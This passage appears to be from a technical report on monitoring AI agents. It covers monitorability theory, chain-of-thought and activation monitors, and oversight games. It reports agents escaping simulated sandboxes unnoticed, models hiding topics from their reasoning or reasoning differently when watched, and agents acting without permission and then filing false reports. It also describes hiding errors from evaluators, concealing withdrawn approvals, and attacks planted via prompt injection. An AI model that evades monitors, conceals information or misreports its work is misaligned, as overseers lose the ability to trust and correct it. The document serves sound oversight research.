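| Responses | Chance that the majority is misleading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 101 | About 2% |
| 301 | About 0.02% |

Kiefer and Sistla prove that the error always falls exponentially in monitorable systems, although it can fall slowly. In an example like this one, halving the gap between the two rates means the monitor needs about four times as many observations.

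The 1,000 deletions are different because each one produces a single informative log entry. If the monitor's later observations don't depend on whether the engineer gave permission, the distance stays at 0.5 and the best balanced accuracy stays at 75%, however long the monitor waits. More generally, good and bad runs can produce different observations without the system being monitorable, because later observations may add too little evidence. If a monitor could observe many independent runs that were all good or all bad, it could eventually tell which they were from any difference between the observations that good and bad runs produce.

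Kiefer and Sistla also describe a monitor that can run indefinitely. It raises an alarm once the observations are, for example, 100 times as likely in a bad run as in a good one. In a monitorable system, a bad run then triggers the alarm with probability 1, and a good run has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it. Like any method that detects violations after the event, this monitor is suitable only for violations that the company can still stop or repair.

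If an agent could estimate how much evidence the monitor had gathered, it might behave well whenever the monitor was close to raising an alarm. The probabilities would then change, contrary to the assumption that they are fixed, and the monitor's error rate might never fall.

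## Giving the monitor more to see

When a monitor makes too many mistakes with the information it has, a company can give it more. But somebody has to build the connection, a model has to read the extra text, and a channel that brings in outside text can also bring in an attacker's instructions. A designer should therefore work out which facts would change the monitor's decisions before adding any of them.

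### The cheapest view that still wins

Bulychev and colleagues describe a controller's view as the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. They assign a penalty to each question and look for the set with the lowest total penalty that still lets the controller win.

For orders-old that set is empty, because a monitor that sees nothing can order a backup and then allow the deletion. So suppose backups are impossible, and the monitor should allow the deletion only if the engineer has approved it and has not withdrawn the approval. The monitor could ask three questions:

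- Does the record contain an approval? (cost 2)
- Does the record contain a withdrawal? (cost 3)
- Does the database carry a "retired" tag? (cost 4)

Another program adds the tag when the engineer approves the deletion and removes it if the engineer withdraws approval. Checking the tag alone is therefore enough, as is answering both record questions.

With k questions there are 2ᵏ possible sets, and testing each one means solving a game of imperfect information. Two shortcuts reduce the number of games. An ideal monitor can ignore any answer it doesn't need, so if a set of questions isn't enough, no smaller part of it is enough either. And once the search has found a set that works, it can discard every set that costs at least as much. In the example, a computer could proceed as follows:

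1. The two record questions work and cost 5. The computer discards the three other sets that cost 5 or more.
2. The tag alone works and costs 4.
3. The approval question alone fails, so asking nothing fails too.
4. The withdrawal question alone fails, which leaves the tag as the cheapest choice.

This takes four games instead of eight. Bulychev and colleagues also reuse some results from one game in the next.

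A designer who starts with every question and drops them one at a time, for as long as the monitor can still win, may not end up with the cheapest set. If the designer drops the tag first, the monitor needs both record questions, so neither can be dropped and the company pays 5 instead of 4.

Choosing which questions to ask can be hard even for a monitor that makes a single allow-or-block decision. Suppose there is one acceptable situation, in which the answer to every question is "no", and many possible violations, each with "yes" answers to a few of the questions. To recognise every violation, the monitor must ask at least one question that each violation would answer with "yes". Deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete. With only a dozen questions to choose from, a computer can try all 4,096 sets.

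### Looking less often

A monitor may also be able to skip some observations. *Selective Monitoring* (Grigore and Kiefer, 2018) studies a monitor that watches a system with fixed probabilities and must decide whether a run is correct or faulty. At each step it can look at the system's output or skip it. It must be as reliable as a monitor that looks every time, while looking as rarely as possible on average.

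For example, a deployment job might copy files, run tests and then start a service on either a test server or the public one. Only the public server is forbidden. The copying and testing give the monitor no useful information, so it can skip both steps and check after the service starts. One check is enough if the service stays on the same server.

Grigore and Kiefer prove that no algorithm can find the best observation schedule for every system with hidden states. But if each output reveals the system's exact state, an algorithm can find the best schedule efficiently. The monitor then waits after each look for as long as it can without risking the loss of evidence. This schedule doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. Grigore and Kiefer computed such monitors for several open-source Java projects.

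These savings apply to a monitor that judges runs, but a monitor that has to block violations before they take effect must check every action that could be one.

### Making violations show

A monitor can sometimes use its control over the system to get evidence. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (1998), Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis start with a system in which a violation could go undetected. They look for a controller that restricts the system so that every violation becomes detectable.

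In the orders-old example, the monitor only ever observes "database gone" after a deletion, whether or not the deletion was wrong. Suppose the agent can delete databases with a shell command, which leaves no trace, or through a ticketing tool, which notifies the owner. If the monitor blocks the shell command, every deletion goes through the tool, and an owner who didn't want the deletion will complain. When the monitor allows a request, it still can't observe whether the engineer gave permission, but the company learns of a wrongful deletion in time to restore the data.

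Finding the best restriction is computationally harder than testing whether violations are already detectable. The best restriction can depend on everything the monitor has seen so far, so the algorithm again has to track sets of possible states, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

### What a query is worth

In the example of 1,000 requested deletions, a log entry makes 750 look safe, but 30 of those are violations. If the monitor also checks the approval record for all 750, it makes 25 queries for each violation it stops. The other 250 requests include 70 violations, so checking those takes about 3.6 queries per violation. The average over all 1,000 requests is 10 queries per violation, which doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

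The value of a query also depends on what the monitor would do without it:

| Log entry | Without a query, the monitor would | Errors that queries prevent | Queries per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Allow | 30 misses | 25 |
| Present | Block | 720 false blocks | 1.04 |
| Absent | Allow | 70 misses | 3.6 |
| Absent | Block | 180 false blocks | 1.4 |

Suppose each query carries a penalty of 1, each false block 5 and each miss 200. Without queries, the monitor with the lowest total penalty blocks everything, for a total of 4,500. A monitor that queries every request makes no errors and has a total penalty of 1,000. Queries are most valuable here because they let a strict monitor approve legitimate work it would otherwise block.

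These figures assume the record is accurate. If it wrongly shows an approval for one in ten of the unauthorised deletions, 750 queries stop only 27 violations, or one for every 27.8 queries. A query is useless if its answer couldn't change the decision, however easy it is to make. The same calculation applies to any other evidence the monitor can gather, such as a second run of the same request with different data.

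### Reading the agent's reasoning

When the agent is a language model, its written reasoning is a convenient source of evidence because it already exists. If the agent writes that the engineer told it to leave orders-old alone and that it will delete the database anyway, the monitor no longer needs to see the engineer's message.

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a large set of tests for how well a monitor can understand an agent from its reasoning. The tests are of three kinds:

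- Intervention: the tester changes the input in a way that affects the agent's behaviour, and the monitor must recognise the effect.
- Process: the monitor must work out how the agent reached its answer.
- Outcome-property: the monitor must say whether the result has a certain property, such as being harmful.

In practical settings, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues could also improve monitoring by asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies. However, a monitor can detect that a hint influenced an answer without being able to detect harm, so a good overall score doesn't show how often the monitor would catch violations.

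The score for an intervention test should account for the chance that the agent would have given the same answer without the change. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) use such a score in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. Suppose an agent answers correctly 20% of the time without a hint and 80% of the time with one. At least 60 of every 80 correct answers with the hint, or 75%, are due to it. If the monitor finds signs of the hint's influence in 60% of those 80 answers, its score is 60/75, or 80%. The score cannot exceed 100%.

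Wang and colleagues used this score to test whether models reveal less when they compute more before writing each word. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times, and in one family of small models the tester can choose the number of loops. The researchers told a 1.4-billion-parameter model to hide its use of a hint, then doubled the loops from four to eight. The score fell from 78% to 42% on logic questions, from 41% to 24% on science and from 54% to 44% on engineering, but stayed fairly stable on five other tasks. Looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

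An agent's reasoning matters most to a monitor when the action itself looks normal, because the reasoning may then be the main clue that something has gone wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in these cases.

Extra text can also distract a real monitor, as Anthropic found when it showed its classifier the agent's prose and tool results. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* tests several ways of presenting the material, including an "extract-and-evaluate" method, in which a monitor picks out suspicious parts of the reasoning and actions before they are scored.

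### Signs that monitoring is getting harder

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended monitoring written reasoning but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Written reasoning is weaker evidence if a model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or can choose what to leave out. OpenAI measures both abilities as rough indicators of monitorability. It found that better base models and some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

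The UK's AI Security Institute measures such properties when it tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, presents the institute's results and concludes that many of the properties are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May, when *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) described how oversight might erode.

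凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the December results, gives these figures:

| What the institute measured | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempted escapes from a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a model code-named DERWENT) |

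A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The 45% rate of unnoticed escapes comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes and a pre-release model with its safeguards switched off. It also leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Including those runs, the rate is about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. It read only the agent's actions, so the experiment doesn't show how many more escapes it would have caught if it had also read the agent's reasoning.

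Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning, although this remained difficult over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control of this kind.

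Some models also take into account that they may be watched. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Test results may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, where the agent might reason differently.

Developers have reported similar declines. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked fall for GPT-6 Astra. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

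When a model's reasoning has become less informative, developers may be able to reverse the change by training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Because the reward concerns the link between reasoning and output, it doesn't directly ensure that a monitor will learn of facts that affect neither.

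### Reading the agent's activations

The monitor can also read the agent's activations, which the agent doesn't produce for a reader. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) tested how much activations add to what a monitor can learn from the text. They built pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, much like the two versions of the engineer's message. In one pair, an agent has to reduce a company's cloud bill and could save enough by stopping a certain group of computers. When the agent looks up the group, it finds either that it may stop the computers or that another team has reserved them. The benchmark has 24 task templates, covering areas such as data exports, access rights and backups, and all the tools are simulated.

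Fayyazi and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better than chance before the decisive fact appears in the agent's context, meaning all the text that the model has received and written so far. The argument goes step by step:

1. Both versions begin with the same task, the same tools and the same random seed.
2. Until the fact appears, the agent receives the same observations in both versions. It therefore produces the same actions.
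3. The agent's context is then identical in both versions. Its activations are too, because the context and the model's weights determine them.
4. A monitor that reads any of this material must raise an alarm equally often in both versions.

The argument about look-alike histories also applies to a monitor that can see everything inside the agent. In the experiments, monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on violations that came before the fact, where 0.5 is chance.

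These scores are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUROC is the fraction of all pairs of one violation and one acceptable action in which the monitor gives the violation the higher score. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable actions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the violation scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC measures only how well the monitor ranks actions, so the designer still has to choose a threshold for flagging them. The number of false alarms depends on that threshold and on how rare violations are.

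The activation monitor takes the numbers from five layers of the model just before the agent writes a tool call, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds them up. Fayyazi and colleagues chose the weights using examples of violations, of other actions, and of the same actions as the violations but taken with permission. Without that last group, the monitor could have learned to detect risky-looking actions instead of unauthorised ones. They also compared scores only within the same model and template, so that the monitor couldn't do well just by picking out tasks that tend to go wrong.

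The experiments covered four models with public weights: Qwen3.8, Muse-Glimmer, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss. At the moment of action, the activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.94. It flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of the critical actions that the agent had permission to take.

Two monitors that read text often did just as well. One was a classifier, trained on the same kind of examples, that read everything the agent had seen and written. The other was a language model with no special training that read the history and the agent's reasoning.

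| What the monitor has to predict | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later violation, just after the fact appears | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A violation at the moment of action, compared with other actions | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| A violation at the moment of action, compared with the same action when authorised | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
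| A violation at the moment of action, all comparisons | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| A false final report | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| A false final report, when the prompt tells the agent to hide its reasoning about permissions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

The third row matters most for the orders-old monitor, because it has to tell an authorised deletion from an identical unauthorised one. Both text monitors did this better than the activation monitor, since the permission appears in the text they read. The trained text classifier also led by 0.71 to 0.66 two actions before a violation, while the agent was still writing its plan. The activation monitor had a small lead just after the fact appeared, and a clear lead over the language model when the agent was told to hide its reasoning.

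Reading the reasoning didn't always help the language model either. When it predicted false reports by three of the agents, it scored 0.68 with the reasoning and 0.70 with the actions alone. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of honest reports, it caught 11% of the false ones with the reasoning and 29% without it. Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read reasoning did better, so the benefit seems to depend on the task and the monitor.

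### Using the readings to stop violations

When the activation monitor flags an action, the system can discard the proposed turn and generate a new one. Fayyazi and colleagues steer the agent during this second attempt by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. They calculated these numbers from the average difference between continuations that led to a violation and those that did not.

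Steering every turn interfered with legitimate work, reducing the share of authorised decisions at which Gemma-4 made progress from 89% to 59%. When the system steered only the turns that the monitor had flagged, the share was 82%, and Gemma-4's violations at the decisive turn fell from 41% to 5.5%. However, 70% of the violations prevented at that turn happened within the next six turns. The agent still had the same goal and context, so checking a single action mostly delayed the violation.

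The best results came from checking every action. The system steered the agent after the first flag, and asked an approver about each later flagged action before it ran:

| Agent | Violations without the system | Violations with it | Authorised tasks completed without it | Authorised tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% | 95.5% | 95% |
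| Muse-Glimmer | 35% | 20% | 100% | 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% | 93% | 93.5% |

The violation rates are high because each test started just before a point where the agent had committed a violation in an earlier run. In ordinary runs, the agents committed violations in 2% to 13% of cases after reading the decisive fact. The approver was also part of the simulation and applied the correct permission rule, which a real approver might not be able to do. When a language model approved requests from the transcript alone, it had to pass 25% of them to a person to keep the same benefit.

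A monitor that read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at the decisive turn as the activation monitor did, but it took 33 seconds per call and used 4 to 64 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. The activation monitor's calculation took less than 20 microseconds on an ordinary processor, so a company could run it on every action and send only the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person.

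Stopping violations also stopped most of the false reports about them. Some agents acted without permission, asked for permission afterwards as if they hadn't yet acted, and then reported that they couldn't do the task. After these late requests, 70% of the final reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. With the system in place, the share of runs with both a violation and a false report fell from 9.6% to 1.1% across three of the agents. An approver who sees only the request can't tell that the action has already happened, so the system needs to request approval before the action runs.

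A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't use this method, because it requires access to the model's activations. Fayyazi and colleagues also didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the monitor, and they cite other work in which models learned to evade monitors of this kind.

Their monitor produces only a score. Tools that turn activations into sentences, such as the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, can give a reviewer some idea of why an action looks suspicious. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Anthropic, December 2026) says that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

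### Facts that the agent does not have

Reading an agent's reasoning or activations can reveal only what the agent knows or believes. If the agent has read the engineer's refusal and asks to delete orders-old anyway, they may show this. If it never opened the message, they can't show whether the deletion was authorised. The monitor therefore needs a second channel that fetches this fact before the action runs, as Fayyazi and colleagues also conclude from their proof.

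An agent can also believe something false. Fayyazi and colleagues tested their monitor on AgentDojo, where attackers planted instructions signed in the user's name. The agents took these for real requests, so the monitor, which was trained to detect knowing violations, didn't react. After the researchers recalibrated it on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, the system reduced successful attacks on 68 other tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. Recalibration could help because the agent's context still showed where the instructions came from, but it can't supply a fact missing from the context.

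A monitor can use both kinds of information together. Suppose that, among the 750 deletions with a log entry, the agent has read the engineer's refusal in 20 of the 30 violations and has read nothing in the other 10. An activation monitor flags 90% of the knowing violations, which is 18. It also flags 10% of everything else, which is 72 authorised deletions and one of the violations the agent doesn't know about. Checking the approval record for these 91 requests stops 19 violations and takes fewer than 5 queries per violation stopped, compared with 25 if all 750 requests are checked.

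That leaves 11 violations among 659 requests. Nine are deletions that the agent could not have known were unauthorised. To find all 11, the monitor would have to check every remaining request, which would take about 60 queries for each violation stopped.

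## Agents with incentives to inform or mislead the monitor

An agent that has read the engineer's refusal could tell the monitor about it. The worst-case game leaves this out because an adversary would send whatever message gets its request approved. But a company has some control over what its agents aim for, since it chooses what to reward during training. If telling the truth serves an agent's aims better than lying, the monitor can use what the agent knows without seeing it.

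Rewarding the truth is difficult because the overseer doesn't know what the agent knows and may reward the wrong actions. Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) illustrates it with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose the overseer wants a string that SHA-256 produces from an input beginning with 111. The agent can easily make one by running the function on such an input. But an overseer who sees only the result, even a more intelligent one, can't distinguish it from any other string of 256 bits, and so has to reward good and bad strings equally. The agent then has no reason to do the task properly.

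In this version, the overseer can easily check the agent's work by requiring the input, running the function on it and comparing the results. This check fails if the overseer instead wants a string that doesn't come from any short input beginning with 111. An honest agent would choose its bits at random, but it couldn't prove that it had. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that the only short proof available here is a proof that a string is bad, which is the input that produced it. An agent that cheated has no reason to reveal that input.

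If engineers digitally sign their approvals, an agent that wants to delete orders-old can pass on the signed approval, and the monitor can check the signature. Even a hostile agent would do this, because the monitor would otherwise block the deletion. But the agent can't prove that the engineer hasn't since withdrawn the approval. A signed withdrawal would prove that the engineer had, but an agent that wants the deletion to go ahead would do better to withhold it.

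One response is to punish concealment severely when it is discovered. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, by Saunders, proposes penalties that grow as the chance of detection shrinks. If hiding a withdrawal is worth 1 to the agent and the overseer discovers it once in 1,000 cases, any penalty above 1,000 makes honesty the better choice on average. For this to work, the set of possible hints must always include one that would expose the concealment, and the agent must understand the penalties correctly. Estimating the chance of detection is another problem. An agent that learns by trial and error might also hide hundreds of withdrawals before its first penalty.

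### Training on what the evaluator can see

Developers train many models on human feedback. People score or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more common. Lang and colleagues (2024) proved several results about what happens when these people see only part of what the model did. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate one of these results as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*.

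Let J(π) be the true average score of a behaviour π, and let J_obs(π) be the average score the evaluator gives it. The evaluation error is Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π). Suppose π* is the best behaviour and π′ is the one that looks best to the evaluator. Then J_obs(π′) ≥ J_obs(π*), and writing each J_obs as J + Δ gives

Δ(π′) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π′).

A worse behaviour can therefore win only if the evaluator's error favours it by at least as much as it is worse.

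Suppose an agent has ten migration jobs. It could finish eight and leave the error messages from the other two in the log, or it could finish six and send the errors from the other four to a file that the evaluator never opens. An evaluator who counts jobs without visible errors scores the first behaviour 8 and the second 10, so training favours the second. The evaluator overrates the second behaviour by 4, which more than offsets its finishing two fewer jobs.

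An agent can also waste effort on making a good impression. Suppose an agent finishes eight jobs without reporting on them and gets credit for only five, because the evaluator sees no evidence of the other three. If it spends time on reports, it finishes only seven jobs but gets credit for all of them. Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors deceptive inflating and the excessive reports overjustification. The evaluation error is the average overrating minus the average underrating, so if training favours a worse behaviour, that behaviour must be overrated more than the better one, underrated less, or both.

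Experiments have since shown that optimising for human feedback can teach language models to mislead people. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) cite studies by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. Lang and colleagues also proposed modelling what the evaluator believes about the parts they can't see. Li and colleagues object that this requires someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended work.

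The outcome is different if the agent pursues the human's real reward instead of the evaluator's score. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, an agent tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best agent therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

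### When a helpful agent should defer

In an assistance game, a human and an AI share a reward that only the human knows at first. A simple example is the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), in which the AI can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. If the human is rational and knows everything relevant, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, because she will allow the action if it helps her and stop it otherwise.

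Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

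| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0 the average payoff of running the code is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. Over the four equally likely cases, their average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

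The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks her first only when it has modern code. Legacy code then runs on both versions and modern code runs only on version 2.0, so the average value is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best the pair can do. The user benefits from being bypassed even though she is perfectly rational, because if the assistant always asked, she would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth +3.

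Because the assistant doesn't ask about legacy code, a user who knows its strategy can infer from a question that the code is modern. But in this example the assistant should bypass her whether or not she makes that inference, because her answers would be the same.

The problem disappears if either side knows everything useful that the other knows. The assistant can always wait if the user has all of its information, and it never needs to wait if it has all of hers. A good enough communication channel also removes the problem. If the assistant could tell the user "legacy" or "modern" before she decided, it could always wait and she would always choose correctly, for an average payoff of 2.

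It would be natural to expect that giving the user more information makes the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show that it can do the reverse. In a variant of their example, there are three equally likely versions of the system and two equally likely types of code:

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

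Suppose first that the user can see only whether her version begins with 1 or 2. The best plan is for the assistant to wait every time. She agrees if her version is 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average of 1.

If she can see the full version number and the assistant still waits every time, she refuses only on version 1.0, and the average payoff rises to 7/6. But the pair can average 4/3 if the assistant runs code A immediately and waits only with code B, because the code then runs in every case except the one with a payoff of -5. This plan wasn't worthwhile before, because she couldn't tell version 1.0 from 1.1 and would have had to refuse code B on both. Giving her more information therefore makes it worthwhile for the assistant to ask her less often.

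Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a limited set of messages, can also make it wait less. More information never lowers the best payoff the user and assistant can achieve together, but a user who ignores what the assistant's behaviour implies can end up worse off when she learns more.

These results matter for safety because the model's payoffs may leave out things the user cares about. Garber and colleagues note that bypassing the user may then be undesirable even when it maximises the payoff. The example also suggests that a company can't treat every unrequested action as a sign of bad intent, because even a perfectly helpful assistant sometimes acts without asking.

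### Hiding information in order to share it

Even a helpful agent may have a reason to hide information. Suppose an engineer must decide whether to restore a database from a snapshot. The restoration works only if the snapshot is intact and the disk has room. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. A successful restoration is worth +1, a failed one −2, and not trying 0.

The agent knows whether the snapshot is intact but can't send messages. It can only show or hide a log that records whether the disk has room, and it hasn't read the log. If it always shows the log, the engineer never restores the database. Even when there is room, the snapshot is as likely to be damaged as intact, so trying to restore has an expected payoff of −0.5. The agent and engineer therefore get an average payoff of 0.

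Suppose instead that the agent hides the log whenever the snapshot is damaged. The engineer then knows that a visible log means an intact snapshot. She restores the database if the log also shows enough room. This happens a quarter of the time and the restore always works, so the average payoff is 0.25. No other strategy does as well. Hiding the log keeps her from learning whether the disk has enough room, but that information is useless when the snapshot is damaged.

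Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effects and give the human strictly more information about the state. Hiding the log meets this definition. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of strategies includes such actions, even though the human is rational and the AI shares her goals. This can happen only if the AI sees something the human does not.

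The result is consistent with the standard theorem that more information never hurts a single decision-maker, because the agent's choice to show or hide the log is itself a signal. If the agent always had to show the log, the engineer would get the facts about the disk but lose what she learns about the snapshot. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole strategy, by what the human learns from it overall, and prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference in this sense. The hiding strategy meets this definition of non-interference, since the engineer learns a fact from it that she would not learn if the agent always showed the log.

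This only works if the engineer knows the agent's strategy. If she takes a visible log at face value, she still thinks the snapshot is as likely to be damaged as not, and she never restores the database. She also can't tell a helpful agent from one that hides logs to cover up its mistakes, because the log is missing in both cases. Letting the agent report that the snapshot is damaged would produce the same payoff without hiding logs, and the company could then treat a missing log as suspicious.

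Emmons and colleagues find two more reasons to interfere, both due to the human's limitations. If she considers only the immediate results of each decision, the AI may restrict what she sees in order to learn her preferences from her choices. The AI no longer has this reason if she can state her preferences directly. And if she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, the AI may withhold some to make her decision easier.

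### Deciding when to ask

*The Oversight Game* applies the idea of shared interests to an agent that decides at every step whether to act or ask. The human can change an action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee that step. An agent that doesn't ask therefore faces no check, unlike an agent whose monitor checks every request.

The main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the human doesn't lose. It holds for a class of games called Markov potential games. In these, each player's expected reward is the sum of a shared part Φ and a private part that the player's own strategy can't affect:

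V_agent = Φ + U_agent(human's strategy), and V_human = Φ + U_human(agent's strategy).

When the agent stops asking in one situation and the human's strategy stays the same, U_agent doesn't change. Any gain to the agent therefore comes entirely from Φ, and the human gains the same amount through Φ. She could still lose through U_human. The theorem rules this out by assuming that U_human doesn't fall when the agent asks less (the ask-burden assumption).

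Suppose the agent's questions teach the human how the system works. If the agent asks less, it raises Φ by 1 but lowers U_human by 3, leaving the human 2 worse off. The assumption does hold if both players have exactly the same reward, but then the guarantee adds little, because anything that helps one helps the other by definition.

The paper also shows that if each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, and the players discount the future by a factor γ, a change that helps the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40, so small differences in each step can add up to a loss almost as large as the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in the paper's grid experiment.

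In experiments with a shared reward, the agent and its overseer learned to cooperate. In the first, set on a grid, an agent trained before the designers added lava would walk through it. The overseer knew only which moves were immediately dangerous and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The pair learned to avoid the lava completely, with the overseer intervening at 28.2% of steps. The second experiment used 144 scenarios with software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the agent and the human overseer. At risky points, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. At safe points, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

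The shared reward in these experiments penalized both players for violations, so both had an incentive to cooperate. The designer also has to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, and both players see the state. In the orders-old case, however, the overseer would see the same request whether or not the deletion was safe.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* adds this missing information. In its example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. The robot's sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see this from the floor. If the shelf is sound, the action is worth +430 to her. If a bracket has partly collapsed, the stack will probably fall, and the action is worth −840. She thinks the chance of a partly collapsed bracket is 30%, so she values the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

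Suppose the robot finds a bad bracket, and asking the operator reduces the payoff by 100. If she treats the question as routine, she relies on her own estimate of +49 and lets the robot continue. The robot can predict this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack falls. Without further evidence, the operator would intervene only if she thought the chance of a bad bracket was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

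Now suppose they both know that the robot asks only when the bracket is bad. When it asks, the operator learns that the action is worth −840 and stops it. The robot gives a 50% probability that she cares about falling stacks. Asking is still worthwhile, because it lowers the payoff by 100 but prevents an average loss of 420. It would be worthwhile at any probability above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare bad brackets are. In the cases in between, which the paper calls a "slab" of avoidable harm, the robot knows about the danger and a question could prevent it, but the operator would ignore the question.

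Repeated experience can also fix the problem. Each attempt with a bad bracket has a 90% chance of an outcome that never happens with a sound one, such as a dropped load. The operator will therefore usually learn the truth after one attempt, but from an accident. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the question this time, so that she takes it into account in the next round. Asking costs 100 and doesn't prevent the first accident.

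Part of the harm arises because the robot can carry out the proposed action or ask, but the game doesn't let it withdraw the proposal. With that option, a robot that shared the operator's goals could cancel the action itself. Cancelling would be the right decision on average unless an operator who didn't mind falling stacks valued the action at more than 840. An agent whose designer lets it withdraw its own requests can act on what it knows without having to convince anyone.

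### Training a monitor to find deception

The comment on the one-way function left open how an overseer could obtain evidence against an action when the agent has no reason to provide it. Li and colleagues reward a separate monitor for finding it. In their game, an agent completes a task, and an evaluator who sees only part of the work rewards it. The monitor then reads the full record and reports either a specific deception or that it found none. A fixed verifier checks the report. If the verifier confirms a deception, the monitor gains and the agent loses.

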